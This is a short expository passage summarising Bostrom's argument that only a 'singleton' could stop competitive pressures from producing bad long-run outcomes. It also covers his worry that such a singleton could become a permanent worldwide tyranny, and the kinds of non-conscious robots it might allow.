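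A country that enforced such rules alone would grow more slowly than rivals that didn't. Bostrom adds that it might give up its protections even before a rival overtook it, because it could foresee being overtaken. He therefore thinks that if competition would otherwise lead to either of his scenarios, only a singleton could prevent it. He does not conclude that anyone should build one now, since it could become a permanent, worldwide tyranny. A singleton would not have to ban every alien mind. It could allow robots that owned property and felt nothing, provided they added more to the world's resources than they took from those who could enjoy them.
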